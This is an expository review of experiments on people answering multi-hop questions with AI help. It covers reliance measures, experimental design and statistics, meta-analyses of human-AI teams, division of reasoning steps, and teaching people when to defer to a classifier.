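An invented example shows how much the numbers can differ. A worker answers 100 questions, then sees the AI's answers, 70 of which are right. On those 70 questions, the worker is right at first on 50 and keeps those answers, then switches to the AI's answer on 15 of the other 20. On the 30 questions the AI gets wrong, the worker is right at first on 10 but switches to the AI's answer on two of them. On the other 20, the worker has made the same mistake as the AI, perhaps by stopping at the same first hop, and keeps the wrong answer.

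| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 73 of 100 answers | 73% |
| Agreement with the AI | 87 of 100 answers | 87% |
| Switching to the AI after disagreeing | 17 of 30 disagreements | 57% |
| Over-reliance, as a share of wrong AI answers | 22 of 30 | 73% |
| Over-reliance, as right answers abandoned per disagreement | 2 of 30 | 7% |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 of 10 | 80% |
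| Relative AI reliance | 15 of 20 | 75% |

The worker's over-reliance is 73% under one formula and 7% under the definition in Raees and Papangelis's own appendix. The worker also achieved complementary performance, scoring 73% with the AI's help, compared with 60% for the worker alone and 70% for the AI alone. A reader who saw only the 73% over-reliance figure would not know this.

The appropriateness view is better for measuring the AI's influence because it doesn't count 20 mistakes the worker had already made against the AI. But it requires a first answer to every question, so it doesn't work for people who see the advice immediately. It also leaves out the worker's failure to notice any of the 20 shared mistakes, which matters in practice. It is best to publish the counts for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, so that anyone can calculate the measure they prefer.

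### When accepting a wrong answer is a mistake

A worker who accepts a wrong answer from an AI hasn't necessarily made a bad decision, though the word "over-reliance" implies that they have. If they can't check the answer and know that the AI is right nine times out of ten, accepting it is the best choice, even when it turns out to be wrong. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make the same point in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* with the example of someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast. Taking it wasn't a bad decision, even if the day stays dry.

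Under one proposal, any experiment that claims to find fault with people's decisions must meet minimum criteria. The researchers must define the decision problem: what might be true, what participants can do, how the information they see relates to the truth, and how each response will be scored. They must also tell participants enough about the problem for a perfectly rational person to work out the best response.

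One of their examples is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. Participants know that the AI is 80% accurate and that each bad decision costs them 50 cents. They also see "the model's confidence in its prediction". But nobody has told them how common delays are, or whether the confidence score takes into account whether the AI predicted a delay. A rational person couldn't work out the chance of a delay from this, so if participants who see explanations follow more wrong predictions, the researchers can't conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

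Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies from Lai and colleagues' survey against these criteria. Seven used tasks with no right answer or measured only perceptions. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten (26%) gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only seven did so in every condition. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged responses by a different rule from the one that set participants' rewards. Some studies told participants the model's accuracy on its test data, then showed them a sample on which its accuracy was different.

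Multi-hop questions have an advantage over most tasks because a careful reader who can see all the paragraphs can find the answer without knowing how accurate the AI is. If the experimenter hides a paragraph, the worker has to rely on the AI's track record, so the experimenter has to disclose it. Workers also need to know whether speed counts, since it may be rational to skip a check that takes a minute and a half.

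People outside the laboratory rarely know how accurate an AI is, but Hullman and colleagues argue that withholding the figure from participants doesn't necessarily make an experiment more realistic. They say participants don't bring their real goals and beliefs into an experiment, so they fill the gaps by guessing what the researchers want, and there is no reason to expect those guesses to reproduce real behaviour. This is a convincing argument against calling people biased, but researchers can still describe what people do with an AI of unknown accuracy, as Hullman and colleagues accept. They also accept that a randomised experiment that fails their criteria can still show that an AI raised accuracy.

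Once a study meets the criteria, researchers can ask why people fall short of the best attainable score, which may be well below 100%. People may start with the wrong idea of how good the AI is, miss something on the screen, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or choose badly given what they believe. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow the AI from how well they can tell its good advice from its bad. Suppose an AI gets 70 of 100 answers right, and two workers each accept 70 answers. The first accepts 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones, no better than choosing at random, and so correctly accepts or rejects 58 of the 100. The second accepts 63 right answers and seven wrong ones, and correctly accepts or rejects 86. Telling the first worker to accept more or fewer answers would not teach them to spot the AI's mistakes.

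### How many workers, and how many tests

Forty workers who answer ten questions each produce 400 answers, but these carry less information than 400 answers from different people, because a careful worker tends to be right on many questions. If the correlation between two answers by the same worker is $\rho$ and each worker gives $m$ answers, the variance of a group's average is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if all the answers were independent. With $m = 10$ and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the 400 answers carry about as much information as 210 independent ones. A researcher who ignores this correlation will find statistically significant effects too often.

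The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of the AI while allowing for differences between workers and between questions:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{ij} + u_i + v_j$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that worker $i$ answers question $j$ correctly, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the worker had the AI's help and 0 if not. $u_i$ stands for how good the worker is, $v_j$ for how easy the question is, and $\beta_1$ for the effect of the help. Including $v_j$ is important when there are few questions. Some of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected measured accuracy on as few as 15 items, and a result that depends on two or three items may not hold for other items.

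Detecting small improvements takes many participants. A between-participant experiment needs about 1,090 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%. The factor of 1.9 raises this to roughly 2,070 answers per group. If each worker answers ten questions, that means 207 workers per group, or over 400 in total. The studies in Raees and Papangelis's review averaged 309 participants across all conditions. Over-reliance is even harder to measure because only the AI's wrong answers count. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, each worker supplied three relevant observations. Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating the whole experiment beforehand, including how much a rational participant could gain from the AI's information. If even that participant would gain little, the experiment is unlikely to show anything.

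Studies with several conditions and outcomes also run many tests. Four conditions make six pairs, and comparing each pair on accuracy, over-reliance and under-reliance takes 18 tests. If the AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below the usual 5% threshold would be about 60%. These tests overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Researchers can name one main comparison in advance or use a stricter threshold. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.3%.

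Time per question is worth recording as well as accuracy, because an AI that halved it would be useful even if accuracy stayed the same. But a worker who checks the highlighted sentences and one who accepts everything unread will both be fast, so times are hard to interpret without $p$ and $q$. The median time is a safer summary than the mean, because a few workers will step away in the middle of a question.

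Measuring confidence also requires comparing it with accuracy. If workers with an AI say they are 90% sure but are right 70% of the time, they are overconfident. Comparing this with their overconfidence without the AI shows whether the help contributed to it. Hullman and colleagues suggest scoring confidence reports with a rule that gives workers the best expected score when they report what they believe. One such rule sets the penalty as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A worker with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

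### What hundreds of experiments add up to

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis combines 370 results from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only studies that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. To compare different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores among participants, with a small correction for sample size.

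People with an AI did better than people alone, with an average $g$ of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an AI outscored about 74% of people without one. But the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with a $g$ of −0.23. It beat both when people were better than the AI ($g = 0.46$), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they studied.

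The results vary a lot around these averages. Among results for the accuracy of decisions, the combination beat both the human alone and the AI alone 44% of the time. The combination did better on tasks with open-ended responses than on tasks with a fixed set of options, but judging an AI's answer to a multi-hop question is closer to a decision, even if the worker has to type the answer. Small experiments are also slightly biased against the combination, because they compare it with the better of two noisy scores, which is likely to be partly due to luck.

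Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed the same 74 papers and argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical experiment had a single session, 30 items, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Where participants saw explanations without feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.31$). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), but it rests on only 24 results, and the true effect could well be zero. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies may explain the contrast. The effect of feedback would be easy to test with multi-hop questions, since the experimenter already has the correct answers.

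In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) published a much larger meta-analysis, in which AI agents find new papers, extract the results and update the averages. It covers only generative AI, excludes Wizard of Oz studies, and shares almost no papers with the earlier one. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with an AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$). They again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.35$), but only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, so this figure describes a small and possibly unusual part of the research.

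Crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants, and people gained more when the AI explained its answers. Neither difference had been significant in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the differences as ideas for new experiments. Smaller studies also reported larger gains over people alone, possibly because small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. The AI agents could have introduced errors, but a second AI system rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no mistakes in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

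## Which steps people do well, and how to share them with an AI

To answer a multi-hop question, someone has to notice that it needs more than one fact, split it into simpler questions, find each fact and combine the facts. A person and an AI could divide these steps in many ways. Choosing among those ways requires knowing how well people do each step alone, and whether people who do the steps well also get the whole question right.

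### How well people do alone

HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA each have two published human F1 scores, an ordinary one and an "upper bound". These are 91.4 and 98.8 on HotpotQA, and 82.3 and 91.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

The 91.4 is the question writers' score. Yang and colleagues compared each writer's answer with those of at least three other workers and used the best match. The writer had made up the question with the two relevant paragraphs on the screen. People who saw HotpotQA questions for the first time scored lower. Trivedi and colleagues' crowd workers scored 84.5, and Min and colleagues' graduate students, who answered only bridge questions, scored 87.4.

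For the upper bound, Yang and colleagues scored each worker's answer against each of the others and kept the highest score for each question. Four workers make six pairs, and one matching pair is enough for a perfect score, even if the other two workers disagree or the matching answers are both wrong. The 98.8 therefore means that at least two people gave much the same answer on nearly every question, but it is weak evidence of how often a typical person is right.

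The 2WikiMultiHopQA scores come from three graduate students who answered the same 100 questions. On average, 80.7% of a student's answers exactly matched the dataset's. The upper bound uses the best of the three answers to each question, which flatters people even more than it might seem. If each person is right with probability $p$ and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of three is right is

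$$1-(1-p)^3$$

With $p = 0.807$, the formula gives 99.3%, so three fairly ordinary readers would together look almost perfect. The students' upper bound for exact matches was only 91.0%, so they tended to miss the same questions. The likely reason is faulty questions, which make up roughly 8% of the dataset. If nine of the students' 100 questions were impossible to answer correctly, each student got about 89% of the other 91 right, and the formula gives an upper bound of 90.9% over all 100, almost exactly the published figure.

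Reaching an upper bound in practice would require already knowing which answer was best. A majority vote can be taken without that knowledge, but it improves accuracy much less. Across the eight question sets Xu and colleagues used, individual workers got 43.5% right and the majority vote got 49.9%.

### Five tasks for forty workers

Su and colleagues pointed out that earlier human scores often came from a few graduate students, and that nobody had systematically measured the separate steps. Their 40 Prolific workers did five tasks with about six questions each, drawn from 2WikiMultiHopQA. Everyone did the tasks in the same order so that they would learn the difference between simple and complex questions as they went. All 40 passed the attention checks, but the researchers excluded one whose answers didn't make sense.

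| Task, in order | What workers did | Correct | Hardest to easiest question | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question | Answered a multi-hop question from its paragraphs | 80.2% | 70.1–91.9% | 97 seconds |
| Splitting | Rewrote a multi-hop question as simpler ones | 78.2% | 64.1–89.7% | 20 seconds |
| Single-hop | Answered ready-made simple questions from the paragraphs | 84.1% | 76.9–100% | 139 seconds |
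| Joining | Answered a multi-hop question from the answers to its simple questions | 97.3% | 94.1–100% | 9 seconds |
| Classifying | Said whether a question was simple or complex | 67.9% | 51.3–82.1% | 11 seconds |

The first three scores are too close to rank, given how few questions there were and how much they varied. Joining was clearly easier than classifying, since even the hardest joining question was easier than the easiest classifying question. The single-hop time, 139 seconds, is longer than the time for a whole question. It probably covers more than one answer, because according to the instructions, workers got several questions at once in that task.

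When workers had to read paragraphs, they most often went wrong by answering a different question, such as "who" instead of "when", or by confusing people with similar names. In the splitting task, they most often left out the last step. For example, to find which of two films came out first, a worker might ask for each film's release date but not ask which date was earlier. Su and colleagues counted this as an error. A program following the list literally would need that last step, but a person wouldn't, and workers got that kind of step right 97% of the time. The 78.2% therefore probably understates how well they understood the questions. Writing out every step for a computer takes some training. For *MoNaCo*, the researchers paid four crowd workers who already knew the required format 50 cents a question.

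Guessing gives 50% on the classifying task, so 67.9% is poor. Someone who was sure of 36% of the questions and tossed a coin for the rest would do equally well. Workers recognised 77.8% of the simple questions and 65.3% of the complex ones. (There were three simple and four complex questions, which would give an average of about 71%, so one of the published figures seems to be slightly off.)

Part of the difficulty may be that the number of hops depends on what the reader already knows. One example of a complex question in the instructions asks when the band with Paul McCartney, Pete Best, George Harrison and John Lennon formed. It counts as complex because the reader has to identify the band first, but anyone who immediately thinks of the Beatles will see only one step.

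### Why the step scores don't multiply

Suppose a two-hop question were a chain of independent steps. A worker would have to split it, answer two single-hop questions and join the answers, and the chance of getting all four steps right would be

$$0.782 \times 0.841 \times 0.841 \times 0.973 \approx 0.54$$

But workers got 80.2% of whole questions right.

Differences between workers could explain some of the gap. If the same careless people fail at every step, more workers get through the whole chain than the product of the step scores implies. But even if the failures overlapped completely, the share who got through could not exceed the lowest step score, 78.2%. To get close to 80%, almost everyone who split a question correctly would have to make no other mistake, which is hard to believe.

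More likely, people don't work through the steps as separate tasks. Leaving the splitting step out of the calculation raises the product to 0.69, which is closer but still too low. A reader who has the whole question and all the paragraphs can also recover from a mistake. Someone who picks the wrong person in the first hop may find that no paragraph gives that person's birthplace, and go back. Others may take a shortcut that skips a hop.

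The three graduate students' results fit this explanation. They had to answer each question and write out the chain of facts behind the answer. On average, 57.7% of their chains exactly matched the dataset's, compared with 80.7% of their answers. Some of the mismatches may only be different names for the same person, but the students could apparently often answer a question without reproducing the dataset's chain.

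The chain calculation would therefore be a bad guide to dividing the work. It predicts that an AI that split every question perfectly would raise accuracy from 54% to 69%, but workers who already get 80% right without writing down any steps might gain nothing from that help.

Su and colleagues suggest that the AI should identify the complex questions, and that people could probably then split them and join the answers. They add that an AI could check people's answers for slips such as giving a date when the question asks for a place. These ideas are reasonable, but they are inferred from human scores alone, since no AI took part in the experiment. People scored 97.3% on joining, so they can do that step, but if a model does it equally well in less than nine seconds, there is no reason to give it to a person. A good division of the steps depends on how much better one partner is at each step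 and how much a mistake there damages the final answer.

### Checking a claim step by step

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people rely on an AI more wisely when they work through the same steps as it does. In a fact-checking task, participants used passages from Wikipedia to judge whether claims were true or false. Each claim had three parts to verify, much like a yes/no multi-hop question. One claim was that the General Agreement on Trade in Services is a treaty, that its purpose is to extend the multilateral trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it.

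The AI split each claim into its parts, judged each part using passages a search program had found, and combined the results into a verdict. It was right on seven of the ten claims in the experiment, close to its 67.7% accuracy on a larger set. The 233 Prolific workers in the final sample gave their own verdict first, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. The last two columns of the table are averages over the five true and five false claims.

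| Group | First verdict | Help from the AI | Final accuracy | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | On the whole claim | Verdict only | 71% | 75% | 66% |
| One-step, steps shown | On the whole claim | Verdict, plus its steps and their results | 67% | 69% | 65% |
| Stepwise | After judging each part | Verdict, plus its steps and their results | 66% | 63% | 69% |
| Stepwise with ratings | After judging each part and rating every passage | Verdict, plus its steps and their results | 62% | 66% | 57% |

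Working through the steps didn't improve overall accuracy, and the simplest arrangement did best. Participants who rated the passages, a step meant to make them read more carefully, reported more mental effort and had the lowest accuracy.

Stepwise work did have one advantage over only seeing the AI's steps. When people's first verdict was right and the AI's was wrong, the one-step group kept their verdict 73% of the time, the stepwise group 65%, and people who saw the AI's steps without having worked through them 47%. A list of plausible steps seems to persuade people, but less so when they have already checked those steps.

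He, Hemmer and colleagues also conclude that stepwise work can help when the AI's advice is misleading, but their results for individual claims only weakly support this. On the three claims the AI got wrong, the stepwise and one-step groups were almost equal on average, at 34.4% and 34.0%. The stepwise group did better on a claim about a moth (26% against 9%), slightly better on one about a party of emigrants (63% against 59%), and worse on one about the company behind the Orient Express (15% against 33%).

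The moth and emigrant claims were false and the Orient Express claim was true, so another possible explanation is that the stepwise group was more inclined to answer "false". A claim is true only if all its parts are, so someone who judges three parts separately has three chances to find something to doubt. Another true claim was about a Wampanoag chief's service in the US Navy, and the passages supplied weren't enough to verify one of its parts. In the one-step group, 80% still called it true, compared with 50% in the stepwise group. Ten claims are too few to show whether this explanation is right, but a designer who wants people to check an AI's steps should decide in advance what people should do when the evidence for one step is missing.

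People in the two stepwise groups judged 73% of the parts correctly. The half who judged the parts more accurately got 70% of the claims right, compared with 58% for the rest. The researchers take this as a sign that working in steps helps when people do the steps well. But careful readers would probably do better in any format, and even the better half only matched the AI's own accuracy.

One exclusion rule may have disadvantaged the stepwise groups. The researchers removed anyone who finished in under 15 minutes. People who judge each claim in one go usually need less time, so the rule could have removed more of the hurried participants from the one-step groups.

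### Sending people only the uncertain steps

In the fact-checking experiment, people in the stepwise groups repeated all the AI's work. Xu and colleagues tried to use human effort only on the steps where the AI needed help. GPT-5-mini split each question into almost nine subtasks on average, answered each one and rated its confidence in the answer. Prolific workers then answered the subtasks with confidence ratings below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and GPT-5-mini combined all the answers into a final one.

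Xu and colleagues used this method only on the questions where the AI was least sure of its overall answer. The table converts their percentages into counts of correct answers on the 122 test questions. "People alone" means the workers' majority vote.

| Questions | Number | People alone | AI alone | Subtasks shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (factual questions) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| QuALITY (long texts) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
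| BIG-Bench (varied reasoning problems) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Deception detection (three sets) | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

The result for FACTS Search is the most relevant because that set includes multi-hop questions that people answer by searching. Sharing the subtasks between workers and the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone, and almost half the subtasks went to workers. With only 20 questions, the advantage could be luck, but it is consistent with people and the AI being good at different steps.

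On QuALITY, sharing subtasks between people and an AI was no more accurate than using the AI alone. Xu and colleagues report that sharing raised accuracy by 25 percentage points over people alone, but people did only 0.5% of the subtasks, so the shared score is in effect the AI's own.

When people and the AI shared the steps, they got every question about whether someone was being deceptive wrong because of how the AI had split the questions. Given a conversation about gardening, GPT-5-mini produced subtasks about the gardening advice and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so workers could not influence the result even by answering their subtasks perfectly. Without the 17 deception questions, people and the AI together got 36 of 105 right, slightly more than people alone (34) or the AI alone (32).

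A bad split is therefore particularly harmful, because good work on the later steps can't make up for it. People who read the whole question, as Su and colleagues' workers did, have a better chance of noticing that they have lost track of what it asks than people who receive only a fragment.

### Correcting the AI's plan

A person could fix this kind of mistake if they saw the AI's split before anyone acted on it. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a system that shows the plan as a diagram, with a box for each subtask and arrows showing which results each one needs. Once the person is satisfied with the plan, AI agents carry out the subtasks by searching the web, calculating, writing code or using everyday reasoning.

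Thirteen people from an industrial research laboratory each used the system on eight questions. For each question, they received a plan that could contain errors and had to correct it and produce an answer. Two of the questions were multi-hop in the usual sense. One asked for the distance between the birthplaces of the basketball players who won the NBA's Sixth Man of the Year award in 1995 and 2023. The plan has to identify both players, find where each was born, and calculate the distance. Other questions required collecting and averaging several facts, such as the number of chapters in each Harry Potter book.

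Participants used a basic version of the system for four questions and a fuller version for the other four. In the basic version, they could edit boxes by hand or send the AI a comment on the whole plan. The fuller version also let them comment on a selected part, and merge or split boxes with the AI's help. They got 37 of 52 answers right (71.2%) with the basic version and 33 of 52 (63.5%) with the fuller one. The difference could easily be chance, but the extra tools clearly didn't produce a large improvement. Participants found editing less mentally demanding with the extra tools, though they took just over eight minutes per question with either version.

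The researchers also scored each finished plan from 0 to 3 for the essential steps it contained. The averages were 2.9 for the basic version and 2.8 for the fuller one, so the plans were nearly complete even though about a third of the final answers were wrong. Most of the wrong answers probably came from mistakes the agents made while carrying out the steps, which nobody caught. Participants checked intermediate results carefully at first, but as they tired during sessions of 70 to 171 minutes, they began to accept anything plausible.

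A separate test without participants suggests why commenting on part of a plan may not have helped. He, Kim and colleagues damaged correct plans for arithmetic problems and gave the AI written instructions for repairing them. The repaired plans gave the right answer 84% of the time when the AI rewrote the whole plan, but only 54.5% when it saw and rewrote just the selected part. When it read the whole plan but rewrote only that part, the rate was 65.7%. An AI given one step to repair, like a worker given one subtask, does worse without the rest of the problem.

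The experiment didn't score people working without the system or the AI working without people. The researchers also supplied the faulty plans, so the experiment can't show whether people improve the plans an AI normally makes. The participants all used language models at least daily, so they are a poor guide to what crowd workers would do with a diagram of boxes and arrows.

### Splitting a question in conversation

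People can also share the steps more informally, by asking an AI for one fact at a time. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) gave 112 Prolific workers nine questions about a 406-page flight manual. Workers could read the manual, ask a chat assistant about it, or do both, and earned a bonus for correct answers.

It isn't clear how many of the nine questions were multi-hop. All the answers were in one document, and the researchers didn't count hops, but they varied how much information a question needed and how widely it was scattered. A question about what a pilot should do when a door opens in flight may need only one passage. Another, about how many conventional grades of aviation fuel the manual mentions, could require combining several. The study is therefore better evidence about searching a long document than about multi-hop questions.

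For each message, the assistant's search program picked the five most relevant of 2,497 excerpts from the manual, and a language model used them to write a reply. If an answer depends on widely scattered passages, five excerpts may not include all of them, so asking several narrow questions can work when asking one broad question doesn't. Most workers began by pasting in the question they had been given. When that didn't work, some split it into smaller questions. Others added context, often a relevant passage they had found in the manual.

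Each worker's assistant used one of three models, with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size). With every model, workers using the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone. Using a smaller model was also less of a disadvantage when people worked with it. The 70-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion one when each answered alone, but Froma and colleagues found no significant difference between the workers who used them. Workers with the smallest model did worse than both other groups.

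However, the comparison with the assistant alone favours people, because the assistant got each question once, in its original wording, while workers could ask as often as they liked and look in the manual. A program that rephrased the question and tried again might have narrowed the gap, and Froma and colleagues suggest testing this. The experiment also had no group working without the assistant, so it can't show whether workers were more accurate with the assistant than they would have been with the manual alone.

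Workers did worst on a question about how long a plane takes to turn around in the air at the standard rate. Turning around means turning 180 degrees, but the assistant often gave information about a full 360-degree circle, which takes twice as long. Many workers copied the full-circle figure even when the assistant mentioned 360 degrees. Su and colleagues' workers made the same kind of mistake when they answered "who" instead of "when". Su and colleagues had suggested that an AI could catch such mistakes, but here the AI introduced the mistake and the workers missed it.

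## Deciding when to let the AI answer

Instead of sharing the steps of a question with an AI, a person can defer, using their mental model of the AI to decide when. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to improve crowd workers' mental models with nine examples of where an AI succeeds and fails. (The "classifier" is the AI, and "exemplars" are examples.)

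### A mathematical model of deferring

Mozannar and colleagues use two functions to describe how a person answers with an AI's help. The predictor, $h$, gives the answer the person would reach alone. The rejector, $r$, is the person's mental model written as a rule. The person uses the AI's answer if $r = 1$ and their own if $r = 0$. The name "rejector" comes from research on the opposite arrangement, in which a program rejects some questions and passes them to a person.

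If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the total cost over a set of questions is

$$L = \sum_{\text{questions}} \big[\, r \times (\text{AI's cost}) + (1-r) \times (\text{person's cost}) \,\big]$$

which is simply the number of wrong answers. The model assumes that teaching doesn't make people any better at answering questions, so it can reduce $L$ only by changing $r$.

For the form of the rejector, the researchers drew on a theory from psychology that people make complex decisions by recalling similar past cases. Suppose a person remembers several teaching examples. Each example $z_i$ comes with a lesson $r_i$, which is 1 for "let the AI answer" and 0 for "answer it yourself". When a new question $z$ arrives, the person compares it with each example using a measure of similarity, $K(z, z_i)$. An example counts only if the similarity is above a threshold, $\gamma_i$. If no example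 counts, the person falls back on whatever they believed before the teaching (their "prior" rejector). If several count, they vote, and more similar examples get more weight:

$$r(z) = \arg\max_{k \in \{0,1\}} \; \sum_{i:\; K(z,z_i) > \gamma_i,\; r_i = k} K(z, z_i)$$

This is a version of the nearest-neighbour rule. The person applies a lesson only to questions similar enough to the example to meet the threshold, so with a low threshold they apply it even to questions that have little in common with the example.

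Suppose an AI is always right about soccer and always wrong about basketball. A person has ten questions on each sport and, working alone, would get 60% right in each. Any two questions on the same sport have a similarity of 0.8, and a soccer question and a basketball question have a similarity of 0.5. Before any teaching, the person answers all 20 questions without the AI.

| What the person has learned | Expected mistakes on soccer | Expected mistakes on basketball | Total |
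|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A soccer example, with a threshold of 0.6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A soccer example, with a threshold of 0.4 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| An example of each, both with a threshold of 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the person learns to let the AI answer soccer questions. With a threshold of 0.4, they conclude that the AI is good at sport in general, and do worse than if they had learned nothing. Adding a basketball example corrects this mistake. Both examples now count for every question, but on a basketball question the vote favours answering alone by 0.8 to 0.5.

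The best example to teach depends on what the person already believes. Someone who starts by answering everything gains nothing from the basketball example, because they already answer those questions alone. Someone who starts by letting the AI answer everything gains nothing from the soccer example, but the basketball example cuts their expected mistakes from ten to four.

### Choosing the examples

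Mozannar and colleagues choose the examples with a greedy procedure. A program tries every example at every allowed threshold, calculates how many mistakes the modelled person would then make, and keeps the example that reduces mistakes the most. The program repeats this until it has enough examples. In the strict version, all the questions a lesson covers must have the same best decision, which rules out the soccer example with a threshold of 0.4.

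A greedy choice can miss the best combination, since the best single example may not belong to the best set of nine. But the researchers prove a limit on how much worse the result can be. Let $L(\varnothing)$ be the number of mistakes without teaching, $L(D^*)$ the number with the best possible set of $m$ examples, and $L(D_m)$ the number with the greedy set. Then

$$L(D_m) \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) L(D^*) + \frac{1}{e}\, L(\varnothing)$$

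where $e$ is about 2.718, so $1 - 1/e$ is about 0.63. In other words, the greedy set prevents at least 63% of the mistakes that the best set would prevent. If an untaught person makes 40 mistakes and the best set would reduce them to 10, the greedy set leaves at most 21.

The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an example adds less when earlier ones already cover some of the same questions. At each step, adding all $m$ examples from the best set would close the whole remaining gap, so at least one of them must close at least $1/m$ of it. The greedy procedure picks an example at least that good, so after $m$ steps at most $(1 - 1/m)^m$ of the original gap remains. This fraction is always below $1/e$, and for nine examples it is about 35%.

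However, the guarantee applies to the modelled person. It assumes that people apply each lesson exactly as widely as intended, and that the program has accurate information about their prior beliefs, how they judge similarity and which questions they tend to get wrong. It also covers only the questions from which the program picked the examples.

In simulations, teaching helped more when the program had information about the people it taught. In one set, people who relied too much on the AI studied 30 examples. With full information, their accuracy ended up 6.4 percentage points below that of the best possible rule. When the program had no information about them and they applied the lessons imprecisely, the gap was 15.1 points, only slightly smaller than the 16.7-point gap without teaching.

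In the experiment with real workers, the program had no information about their abilities or prior beliefs. This probably mattered less than in the simulations, because the AI was either always right or always wrong on each topic, so the best decision was nearly the same for everyone.

### Nine lessons and a test

The researchers recruited 150 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and randomly assigned 50 to each of three groups. The questions came from HotpotQA, excluding yes/no questions. To make them harder, the researchers removed one supporting sentence from the two paragraphs, but never the one containing the answer. The answer was therefore always in the text, though workers couldn't always work out that it was the answer.

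The AI was simulated. A program sorted the questions into 11 topics, such as plants, films, soccer, other sports and politics, and the researchers randomly chose whether the AI would always be right or always be wrong on each topic.

The first group studied nine examples chosen by the greedy procedure. In one that Mozannar and colleagues show, the question asks which of two plant genera, *Nothoscordum* or *Callirhoe*, is native to more continents. The worker answered it or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and the AI's. The next screen used two more questions to show how far the lesson applied. One, about the organic material that clementines have less of than oranges, was among the least similar questions that the AI still got wrong. The other, about an aquifer in Nebraska, was just outside that range, and the AI got it right. The screen also listed typical words for the topic,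 including "shrubs", "species" and "flowering". Finally, the worker wrote down a lesson.

The lesson shown with this example is that the AI is bad at chemistry and flowers but not at geology or geography. The topic was plants, so the mention of chemistry probably came from the clementine question, whose passage begins with the formula of citric acid. An example meant to show the limits of a lesson can also suggest a wrong lesson.

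The second group learned with LIME, an established method for highlighting the words that most influence a model's output. These workers answered nine questions with feedback and wrote lessons, then looked through nine more examples. They didn't see the boundary questions or the list of typical words. The third group received no teaching.

Everyone then answered 15 test questions without feedback. For each one, they could highlight an answer in the text or press a button to let the AI answer. The AI was right on seven of the 15. While deciding, workers in the two taught groups could see the lessons they had written but not the AI's answer. Untaught workers had no lessons but could see the AI's answer.

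| | Greedy teaching | No teaching, AI's answer visible | LIME teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on all questions | 58.2 | 57.6 | 52.9 |
| F1 on self-answered questions | 67.6 | 57.6 | 56.9 |
| F1 on deferred questions | 50.7 | 57.8 | 48.1 |
| Share of questions deferred | 55% | 49% | 45% |

The AI alone scored 46.7%, or seven out of 15. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that teaching helped people recognise when to answer for themselves, but not when to defer to the AI.

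### How well the workers deferred

Someone who deferred at random would score about 46.7 on the deferred questions, because the AI was right on 46.7% of the test. The greedy-teaching group scored 50.7, with a margin of error of 4.7, so its deferrals may have been no better than random.

Since the AI's answers scored either 1 or 0, the averages also show roughly how often each group deferred to it when it was right and when it was wrong.

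| Group | Deferred when the AI was right | Deferred when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy teaching | 60% | 51% |
| No teaching, AI's answer visible | 61% | 39% |
| LIME teaching | 47% | 44% |

A worker who had learned every topic perfectly would have deferred 100% of the time in the first column and 0% in the second. Workers given greedy teaching came closer to this than workers given LIME teaching, who could barely tell the two kinds of question apart. But seeing the AI's answer helped more than either kind of teaching.

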